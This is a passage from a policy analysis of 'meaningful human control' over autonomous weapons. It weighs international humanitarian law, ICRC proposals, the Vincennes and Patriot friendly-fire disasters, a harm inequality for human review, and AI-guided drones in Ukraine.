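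The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. For the smaller Mini Harpy, IAI (2025) lists a camera as well as a radar seeker, the ability to abort and attack again, and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. It has a range of 100 kilometres and can fly for an hour. According to the ICRC, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the commander has both drones and the radar is 80 kilometres away, existing law may therefore require the Mini Harpy. If the radar is 150 kilometres away, the Mini Harpy cannot reach it, and the law may permit the Harpy. A standard that required a person to see each target would forbid the Harpy at either distance, which might leave the raid unprotected.

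The largest gap in the law concerns the duty to cancel an attack. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft photographs the radar in the car park at half past two. The commander should now cancel the attack, but nobody can recall the drone. It is unclear whether the commander has broken the law. Artillery is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell, but a shell is in the air for a minute or so and a Harpy for hours. The treaty does not specify how long a weapon may remain beyond recall.

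The ICRC infers from this duty that designers must enable users to monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time. It exempts weapons that destroy or neutralise themselves once they no longer serve the purpose of the launch. If the commander launched the Harpy only to protect the one o'clock raid, it would have to disable itself after that raid, which would save the patients. If the commander also wanted to clear the way for an evening raid, the Harpy could keep searching until six. A control standard could close this gap by requiring a recall link for any weapon that searches for more than a few minutes near civilians.

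States that buy the Harpy must review its legality before using it if they are parties to Additional Protocol I. Israel, which makes it, is not a party. A reviewer considers a weapon's normal or expected use, and the Harpy would probably pass because an air force can use it lawfully over the sea or a desert. The reviewer might forbid crews to use it near towns. But several air forces operate the drone, and China had bought it by 2004, so reviewers in different states can set different conditions for the same weapon. A shared standard would give them the same conditions if it was specific enough.

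### How long and how wide one attack may be

Several of these duties apply to each "attack", and states disagree about what that word covers when a weapon's software determines when it strikes. For example, the commander might launch ten Harpies that destroy ten radars, one of them beside the hospital.

| What counts as an attack | Number of attacks | When a person must judge | Result at the hospital |
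|---|---|---|---|
| The whole operation after launch | One | At launch | The commander may weigh the patients' deaths against all ten radars |
| Each strike, beginning when a radar triggers it | Ten | At each strike | No person is in a position to judge |
| Each strike, beginning at launch (the ICRC's view) | Ten | At launch, for every possible strike | The commander must justify the strike on this radar, though a coordinated raid may add to its value |

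The ICRC's interpretation is the most workable. Treating the whole operation as one attack invites the stretching of "attack" that Roff and Moyes feared, and starting each attack at the trigger means the duties apply when nobody can perform them. The ICRC's interpretation also has a precedent in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine.

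Under that precedent, an attack that begins when soldiers lay a mine can last for twenty years. The ICRC tells a commander when to judge an attack and how many strikes to consider, but it does not say how long that judgement remains valid.

Sometimes a commander can work out such a figure. If the radar travels at 30 kilometres per hour, it can reach the hospital 24 minutes after the last sighting, so an assessment that considered only the open country is out of date by 12.24. The commander could end the search by then, or search for the full six hours but exclude the town. Either limit would have saved the patients, and a careful commander could derive both from existing law. This supports the view that the law is sufficient, at least for commanders who accept the ICRC's interpretation. Governments that average the harm, or treat the operation as one attack, have no obvious reason to adopt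 either limit.

### The redundancy dilemma

The general objection to a separate standard is a dilemma:

Premise 1: A standard of human control requires either no more than existing law or something more.

Premise 2: If it requires no more, it is redundant.

Premise 3: If it requires more, existing law cannot justify the addition.

Conclusion: Any standard that is not redundant needs a justification of its own.

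Premise 1 leaves out the possibility of a standard that requires less than the law, but Crootof's floor would rule out such a standard anyway. The argument is good against people who claim both that human control is already the law and that it would transform the law. It does not show that the extra justification is missing.

"Out of the Loop", an influential 2013 article by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the existing rules on weapons and targeting can deal with unlawful uses. Even a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects might be lawful in a remote desert or on the high seas, where it would encounter no civilians. The argument fits the Harpy well, because a general ban on the drone would forbid even attacks that endanger only the people operating the radar, whereas under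 the existing rules an attack in the desert can be treated differently from one in the car park.

Russia used a similar argument at the September 2026 preparatory meeting. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that there were no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions. Russia also wants each state to choose its own form of human control. These two positions are consistent if the law requires a result, such as sparing civilians from excessive harm, and leaves the methods to governments. But in the hospital case, governments can disagree about what result the law requires, since they can differ over whether a 5 per cent risk of killing 40 patients makes the launch unlawful. If each government decides that for itself, the existing rule does not provide a common answer.

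The United States, which also relies on existing law, said at the same meeting that the Group needed more time to work out in detail how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. The Group would not need to do this work if the rules were undisputed. The United States proposes continued discussion and voluntary exchanges about national practice, which might reveal how far governments differ but would not oblige them to agree.

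Premise 2 is the weak point because the dilemma overlooks clarification. A text can specify an existing duty without creating a new one, and this can be useful even if it forbids nothing that the law, correctly applied, would permit. Commanders would know the limit before launching the weapon, and manufacturers before designing it. The ICRC argued in a June 2026 advocacy paper that new rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns. According to Varella, the ICRC likewise asked the Group in March for a text that would go beyond restating the law by clarifying how it applies and adding specific measures.

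But exact specifications tend to go a little beyond the law. A 24-minute limit would be right for this radar and this hospital, but as a general rule it would also cut short searches over an empty ocean, where six hours may be lawful. Whoever proposes the rule has to justify it, as the dilemma requires, with the fairly modest argument that fewer mistakes and easier checking are worth losing some lawful attacks.

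Ethics could justify a larger addition. If someone ought to decide personally whether to risk the patients' lives to destroy the radar, a lawful estimate made at noon is not enough. The argument is weaker in the desert. The radar's operators may die there without anyone having considered them individually, but so may people killed by ordinary artillery fire. Anyone who wants a person to judge every Harpy strike, wherever it happens, must explain why the machine's role requires this when much artillery fire does not.

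In March 2026 some delegations objected that certain concepts, particularly human control, do not appear in the existing texts. As Varella reports, Pakistan replied that governments should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century, not whether the words already appear in humanitarian law. Pakistan's reply answers the objection, because states negotiate treaties partly to create rules that they do not yet have, but it does not show that the benefits of any particular safeguard outweigh its drawbacks.

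### What the ICRC would restate and what it would add

The ICRC working paper of August 2026 separates much of the existing law from its proposed additions. The draft report includes a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The working paper said that this ban, read with the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, "reflects and operationalizes" the existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It described the measures on human judgement and control as practical guidance, and said that testing in realistic and variable conditions would help to make control meaningful and the law easier to obey.

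The ICRC proposed two further provisions so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It gave separate reasons for each.

It supported the ban by citing the danger of attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers, which are already unlawful. It also warned that armed groups and criminals might acquire such weapons, and that police might use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort. These reasons could not all come from the law of armed conflict, because some of the harm would happen outside armed conflict.

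To explain its proposed restriction on targets, the ICRC gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Limiting targets to objects such as tanks and radars reduces the risk of hitting civilians in this way, but it would also forbid some lawful attacks, such as one on a bus still carrying soldiers. The ICRC is therefore proposing to go beyond existing law partly to make violations of that law less likely.

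Neither addition would protect the hospital, because the Harpy attacks an object that is military by nature. Protection would have to come from the provisions that apply existing law, especially the requirement to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. The ICRC's earlier position paper would go further by restricting autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. That rule would clearly forbid a search area containing the town but allow a Harpy over the open sea.

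The line between restating existing law and adding to it is less clear than the working paper suggests. In the position paper, the ICRC says its recommendations are grounded in existing principles and that a rigorous legal review should already impose many of the limits it wants. But it also calls those limits additional to existing law. Both can be true if the general rules lead to a limit in most circumstances and a treaty would impose it in all of them. The provisions closest to existing law were also no easier to adopt. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil complained that the Group's final report failed to recognise the existing prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit.

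### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW itself includes a specific rule that was added to general ones. Humanitarian law had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether this covered lasers that destroy soldiers' eyesight. A 1988 legal memorandum for the US Army concluded that using lasers against people was lawful. Others thought that permanent blindness was plainly unnecessary suffering.

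In 1995 the parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It does not cover blindness that is an incidental effect of lawful uses of lasers, so armies could keep their laser rangefinders and target markers.

Negotiators did not have to settle whether the general rule already prohibited these weapons. The protocol either ended a dispute about how that rule applied or added a new prohibition that governments thought worthwhile. Governments could adopt a rule on human control in the same way, without first proving that existing law contains it.

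However, the laser ban was easier to write and accept than a limit on the Harpy would be. The ban is based on what a weapon is designed to do, which a reviewer can check before anyone uses it, whereas the danger of a Harpy depends on where and for how long a crew lets it search. The ICRC also attributes the ban's success partly to its timing, because no army had yet fielded blinding lasers. Several air forces already own the Harpy.

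## Two air-defence disasters and whether human control costs lives

Even if meaningful human control adds something useful to existing law, it could still be a bad idea if following it got people killed. Some critics expect that it will, once machines are better than people at telling targets from bystanders. Air defence offers some evidence, because its crews have shared decisions with computers for decades and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes. Two of these disasters seem to support opposite conclusions. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser misread data that its computers had recorded correctly, and shot down an airliner. In 2003 the software of American Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, and the crews relied on it.

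### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The scheduled half-hour flight to Dubai was running 27 minutes late, and its normal route passed over the fighting. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

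The cruiser's Aegis system combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and direct missiles at them. It also recorded what the radar detected and which buttons many of the operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared these recordings with the crew's accounts.

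| | Aegis recordings at launch | The crew's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode III, and Mode II, which only military aircraft use |

The first mistake concerned a transponder signal, the coded reply an aircraft sends to a radio query. Soon after Flight 655 took off, an operator aimed a query at the area around the airport and once received a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the crew believed him, although Aegis never registered a military code from Flight 655.

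The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. One petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress who expect an attack unconsciously distort whatever doesn't fit. The navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, gives a more mundane explanation. Aegis had replaced the airliner's original track number, 4474, with one from a nearby frigate, and 4474 had been reassigned to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about 4474, he was given the jet's data, which showed it descending at 450 knots. The inquiry's timeline partly supports this, since an operator briefly called up data for that jet showing a speed of 448 knots. If Cox is right, Aegis recorded the flight correctly, but its track numbering helped to mislead the crew.

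People were involved at every step. The captain, William Rogers, held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles because it was not emitting a fighter's radar signals. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. After Rogers decided to fire, several operators still had to press the right buttons in the right order to launch. One of them pressed a request button more than twenty times while a colleague struggled to complete the authorisation.

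The inquiry thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his command system. Critics of human control can fairly cite this opinion, but it concerns a captain with better information, not a machine firing by itself. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. American forces in the Gulf also had guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An automatic rule to fire at any such aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have destroyed the airliner too, but a rule that also required the aircraft to be descending would have spared it.

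The senior officers who reviewed the US Department of Defense inquiry disagreed about whether a more careful crew would have saved the flight. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". He noted that the officer advising Rogers could have checked it with a glance at the display in front of him. Crowe doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight at the ship. Crist's view seems more plausible, because Rogers had already waited once when he lacked a confirming sign, and clear evidence that the aircraft was climbing would probably have given him more reason to wait.

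Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. The large screens in front of him could not show current altitude. Crowe recommended that the screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This would have given Rogers more control in Roff and Moyes's sense, which calls for accurate information.

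A person also made the right judgement that morning, on a less advanced ship. David Carlson, captain of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, saw on his radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he didn't pass this on because he assumed the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system. Its software classifies approaching aircraft and missiles, and its interceptors shoot them down. Its main job during the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen.

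One of these aircraft was a British Tornado returning to an airbase in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply. The crew fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men on board.

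The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a long chain of failures. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

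The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused its training on false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

In early April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the software misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary contains much less about this case, and the full report is classified.

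In the Tornado shootdown, the operators neither caused the mistake nor prevented it. A fully automatic battery would also have fired, perhaps sooner. A second confirmation button would not have helped, because the person pressing it would have seen the same symbol and had the same training. A crew with a link to headquarters and practice at recognising false alarms would have had a better chance of avoiding the mistake. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

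The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that there was no reason to fire at any aircraft because Iraq's air force was grounded. A rule against firing at aircraft would not by itself have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were firing at an anti-radiation missile. But such missiles normally come from aircraft, so a crew with time to think might have asked who could have launched this one if no Iraqi planes were flying.

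Army training had made such reasoning less likely. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board attributed part of the problem to how far friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, over 4,500 for every ballistic missile the Patriots engaged. The Patriots' "largely automatic" operating procedure was suited to heavy missile attacks rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

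### Similar mistakes since 2024

In December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both airmen survived. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that US Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says* reported that an investigation had begun. The public record does not establish which weapon hit the jets or how much of the decision was automatic, so the case is not yet evidence for or against human control.

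Soldiers in Denmark may have made the same kind of mistake with less technology. In September 2025, when the public was very anxious about unexplained drone flights, soldiers at a training area fired 43 shots at what they took to be a drone. The military still says it was a drone, but sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) relays evidence from the Danish broadcaster TV2 that it may have been a passenger plane.

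Crews can also make the opposite mistake. In January 2024 an enemy drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base.

These incidents show that trained people still misidentify aircraft in both directions, but not how often they do, because nobody publishes the number of times a crew correctly held its fire or correctly overruled a machine.

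### The argument from better machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he gave several reasons. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it can wait to be sure of a target where a soldier would shoot first. It doesn't act from anger or revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also argued that robots could avoid scenario fulfilment, and gave the *Vincennes* as his example.

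In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argue that if machines come to distinguish soldiers from civilians more accurately than people do, requiring human control will lead to some civilian deaths that the machines would have avoided. They therefore oppose a ban and would rather let norms develop gradually, alongside the technology.

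The *Vincennes* supports Arkin only in part. The crew's fear did not affect the recordings. But a machine defending a ship with hundreds of people on board cannot hold fire as long as one that risks only itself, so it loses most of the advantage of not fearing for its life. The Patriot shootings also show that software, like people, can mistake an aircraft for an expected threat. Engineers had defined a dangerous missile so broadly that a descending Tornado fitted the definition.

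Arkin, Anderson and Waxman's claim is about what machines may become, so accepting it doesn't require relaxing any rule today. It is still a serious objection to a permanent rule. If a treaty requires a person to approve every target, and machines later become much more accurate, the treaty could be hard to change, especially in a forum that decides by consensus.

### When a human check saves lives

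One can state the conditions under which this argument works. Suppose a machine proposes engagements and a person reviews each one before the weapon fires. Let

- p be the share of proposed engagements that are wrong
- d be the share of wrong ones that the reviewer stops
- f be the share of right ones that the reviewer mistakenly stops
- Hc be the harm from a wrong engagement, such as a downed airliner
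- Hm be the harm from a missed engagement, such as a missile that gets through
- D be the average harm that comes from the delay.

Without review, the expected harm per proposal is p × Hc. With review, the wrong engagements that the reviewer fails to stop cause p × (1 − d) × Hc, the mistaken refusals cause (1 − p) × f × Hm, and the delay adds D. Subtracting one total from the other shows that review reduces harm only if

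p × d × Hc > (1 − p) × f × Hm + D

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm that the reviewer causes.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a wrong engagement does five times as much harm as a missed one (Hc = 10, Hm = 2), and the delay does no harm. An ordinary reviewer stops 40 per cent of the wrong engagements and 10 per cent of the right ones. A better-informed reviewer stops 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones.

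| Reviewer | Wrong proposals (p) | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 per cent | 0.20 | 0.19 | Barely helps |
| Ordinary | 2 per cent | 0.08 | 0.196 | Does harm |
| Ordinary | 1 per cent | 0.04 | 0.198 | Does harm |
| Better-informed | 2 per cent | 0.16 | 0.098 | Helps |

The ordinary reviewer does as much harm as good when about 4.8 per cent of the machine's proposals are wrong, and more harm than good below that rate, as the critics say. For the better-informed reviewer, the break-even rate is about 1.2 per cent. Whether human review makes the same machine safer can therefore depend on how well informed the reviewer is.

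Even then, a machine's accuracy does not settle the question, because d may change as the machine improves. If engineers first remove the errors that people also find easy to spot, the remaining ones may fool the reviewer too. But if the remaining errors would look absurd to anyone, a reviewer could stay useful even when very few proposals are wrong.

The Patriot figures show why p can be high even when a machine rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one for every 20,000 flights. But if we count only those two shootings and the nine engagements of real missiles, 18 per cent of the engagements were wrong. That is far above the level at which the ordinary reviewer breaks even, though it covers completed engagements, not everything the software proposed. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, about 0.2 per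 cent would have been wrong. The case for review therefore depends on how many real threats there are as well as on how good the software is.

Whether human review saves lives also depends on how much harm a missed missile would do. The coalition feared chemical warheads. If a missed missile does twice as much harm as a wrong shot (Hm = 20), the ordinary reviewer in the Patriot example prevents 0.73 units of harm but causes 1.64. This makes the crew's readiness to fire easier to understand, even though it killed three people on their own side.

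Delay does not always do harm, either. D would have been negative for the Tornado because waiting would probably have corrected the classification, though the same wait could have killed the Patriot crew if the target had been a real missile.

The *Vincennes* doesn't fit this scheme, because there the people proposed the engagement. The inequality can be applied with the roles reversed, so that p is the share of the crew's proposals that are wrong and d is the share of those wrong proposals that a computer would stop. A computer warning that the target was climbing and had sent no military code might have served as a check on the crew. Arkin proposed something similar, an "ethical governor" that would block a robot's unlawful attacks. Meaningful human control doesn't forbid a machine from vetoing a person's shot, so a rule could require both a human decision and a machine check. This would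 give up some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, but it would answer much of the argument from the *Vincennes*.

### How well people correct machines

Experiments outside the military give some idea of d and f. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to fall short when the task was to choose between options, which resembles a targeting decision, and when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone.

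This supports the critics' claim that a person can make a good machine worse. But accuracy, the usual measure in such experiments, treats a wrong shot and a missed one as equally bad. If Hc and Hm are equal, the ordinary reviewer helps only when more than 20 per cent of the machine's proposals are wrong. With the invented harms used above, the reviewer helps once more than 4.8 per cent are wrong. When the machine's error rate is between 4.8 and 20 per cent, the reviewer therefore saves lives despite lowering accuracy.

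A later medical experiment found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them consult the language model GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnoses, though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. These doctors trusted GPT-4 too little, unlike the Patriot crew, whom the army had trained to trust their system too much.

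Public experiments closer to military work are rarer. One is Cummings's Tomahawk experiment. Another is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that training could raise d, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

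In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz doubts that training can do much. She argues that AI targeting systems narrow what operators can judge, because they select what operators see, offer a short list of options and work at a speed that discourages reflection. If she is right, d is close to zero for such systems, and review adds delay without catching mistakes. That would strengthen the argument against nominal review, but it would not show that the machine is safe. She concludes that we should doubt whether people can meaningfully control these weapons.

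### What the calculation leaves out

No army publishes the figures needed to test the inequality. On a test range, a manufacturer can measure how often software mistakes a Tornado for a missile, but p also depends on the enemy's tactics, the number of friendly aircraft and whether somebody has loaded the codes. Anyone who says that human control already leads to more deaths, or to fewer, is guessing. The missing figures are a problem for both sides, but a bigger one for a government that wants to remove the reviewer, because it could collect them and chooses what to release.

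The inequality also measures harm per engagement and takes the number of engagements as given. That is reasonable in missile defence, where the enemy decides how many missiles to fire, but an army that hunts for targets decides how often to attack. Suppose automation halves the average civilian deaths per strike but makes strikes so easy that the army carries out three times as many. Total civilian deaths then rise by half. Schwarz reports that the US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let tank crews find and engage targets three times as fast as they could manually. Extra strikes are not always worse, since they may be lawful and may shorten a war. But we cannot tell from a machine's accuracy per strike whether fewer people will die.

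Identical machines can also fail together. If each of 1,000 munitions has an independent 1 per cent chance of misidentifying a bus, about ten will do so. If they all share a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of causing that error on a given day, usually none will fail and occasionally all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but the shared flaw could cause a massacre before anyone noticed it. A varied group of human reviewers offers some protection against this.

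However, people are less independent than that suggests. Four members of the *Vincennes* crew believed the airliner was descending, and Crowe doubted that they had reached this belief independently. Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same software. A shared software flaw is at least easy to correct everywhere at once, while retraining thousands of people takes years.

The inequality leaves out the moral argument that a person ought to make the decision to kill, which doesn't depend on error rates. Someone who takes this view should still say how many additional deaths would be too many, because the people who die as a result also deserve consideration. The two disasters also show that a personal decision may do little for the victims. Rogers deliberated, under great pressure, about the crew of an F-14 that wasn't there, and the Patriot crew didn't know there were people inside the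 object on their screen.

Most of the argument about lives addresses the version of the standard in which a person approves each shot. Wood (2026), a philosopher, argues that people can have meaningful control of a weapon that nobody supervises after launch, if the limits they set on its targets and use make it an extension of their own will. He compares this to setting a thermostat. The device switches the heating on and off by itself, but the person who chose the temperature controls it.

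Several remedies for the Patriot shootings are of this kind. The army could have narrowed the missile criteria to the threats that Iraq actually posed. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the British inquiry thought planners might have sent the Tornado by another route if they had considered the batteries' positions. People make these decisions in advance, with time to think, and the decisions reduce the number of wrong proposals without delaying firing. However, narrower criteria could let an unfamiliar missile through.

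A drawback of Wood's account is that a machine can count as under human control even when people have set it carelessly. In his own example, the thermostat adjusts to its owner's thick sweater and chills a visitor who is ill. Wood says that the thermostat is still under the owner's control, and that the owner has failed in a duty to the visitor. By the same reasoning, a Patriot battery with carelessly broad criteria could be under meaningful human control when it shoots down a friendly aircraft. That is a good reason to hold the army responsible for the settings. But the standard would then also need to require that people choose the settings carefully. Otherwise, the settings that helped to kill the Tornado's crew would meet it.

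## Drones in Ukraine and whether restraint survives competition

Armies might abandon a standard of human control once it started to make them lose battles, even if it were clear, lawful and good for civilians. The war in Ukraine is the best available test of this, because jamming there makes drones less effective for both sides when a pilot has to steer them until they hit.

### Why the link fails near the target

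Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone ten kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the noise 100 times more strongly than the pilot's commands. At 100 metres from the jammer, the ratio is 10,000. Armies put jammers beside what they want to protect, and a diving drone drops behind trees and buildings that block the pilot's signal. The link therefore tends to fail in the last seconds of the attack, when steering matters most.

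The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* reports that jamming has made thousands of drones crash early and that each side now builds millions of drones a year. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away says he could not have hit it without help from software.

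One remedy for jamming keeps the pilot in control throughout the flight. The drone unwinds a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands, so radio noise cannot disrupt them. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, date this method to 2024 and think it made much jamming obsolete. But the fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break.

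The other common remedy is terminal guidance, in which software takes over for the final approach:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and finds it on the video.
2. The pilot marks the target, and the software stores its appearance.
3. The software finds the same object in each new image and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on to the marked object.

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot now working as an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this arrangement in an interview relayed by El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Jamming is one reason for it. Another is that the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellites.

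A drone with terminal guidance resembles a Javelin missile in that a person chooses the target. Both fall outside the characterisation that governments adopted in Geneva in September 2026.

A drone that chooses its own target may carry the same camera and computer, but its users give it only an area and a category, such as "truck". Some drones fall in between. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to the target's area, where the drone searches for the target and identifies it by itself. Even if the pilot has flown it almost the whole way, the software makes the final selection. Terminal guidance can also select a target unintentionally. If a marked truck passes under trees and the software searches for something similar, the drone may lock on to the next truck in the convoy.

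### Scale and hit rates

AI guidance first came into large-scale use on small Ukrainian quadcopters in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art, a publication on the war. The longer-range drones can also find their position without satellite navigation by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images, according to the Ukrainian defence ministry's description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

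The best figure for scale comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a report for the defence publisher Janes. An unnamed defence source confirmed that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, about 110 a day, and said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The figure does not show how often software chose the target. Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, whereas Zhluktenko includes it among drones whose operators mark the target first. Both descriptions may be correct if crews do not use everything the software can do.

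Evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, is usually said to raise the share of successful strikes up to fourfold, which could mean from 5 to 20 per cent or from 20 to 80. "Up to" describes the best result, not the average, and some of the gain may come from skill if units give drones with the module to their best pilots. Nobody has published an independent test, which would need to count launches with and without the module in similar weather and against similar jamming.

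The claim that terminal guidance is militarily useful has better support, since armies keep buying it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the 2015 definition of meaningful human control, writes in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* that greater autonomy was among the innovations that reversed recent Russian gains. He also credits longer-range weapons and success in the Black Sea, so we cannot tell how much autonomy contributed by itself.

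Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed soldiers and manufacturers and found, in February 2026, that people still made the lethal decisions and that AI mainly sped up analysis, navigation and tracking. In June, Valle reported in a Norwegian engineering magazine that pilots still flew the drones manually to the target, and judged that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily (*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, 2026).

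### Cases of target selection by machine

The best-documented exception happened on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. A small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times).

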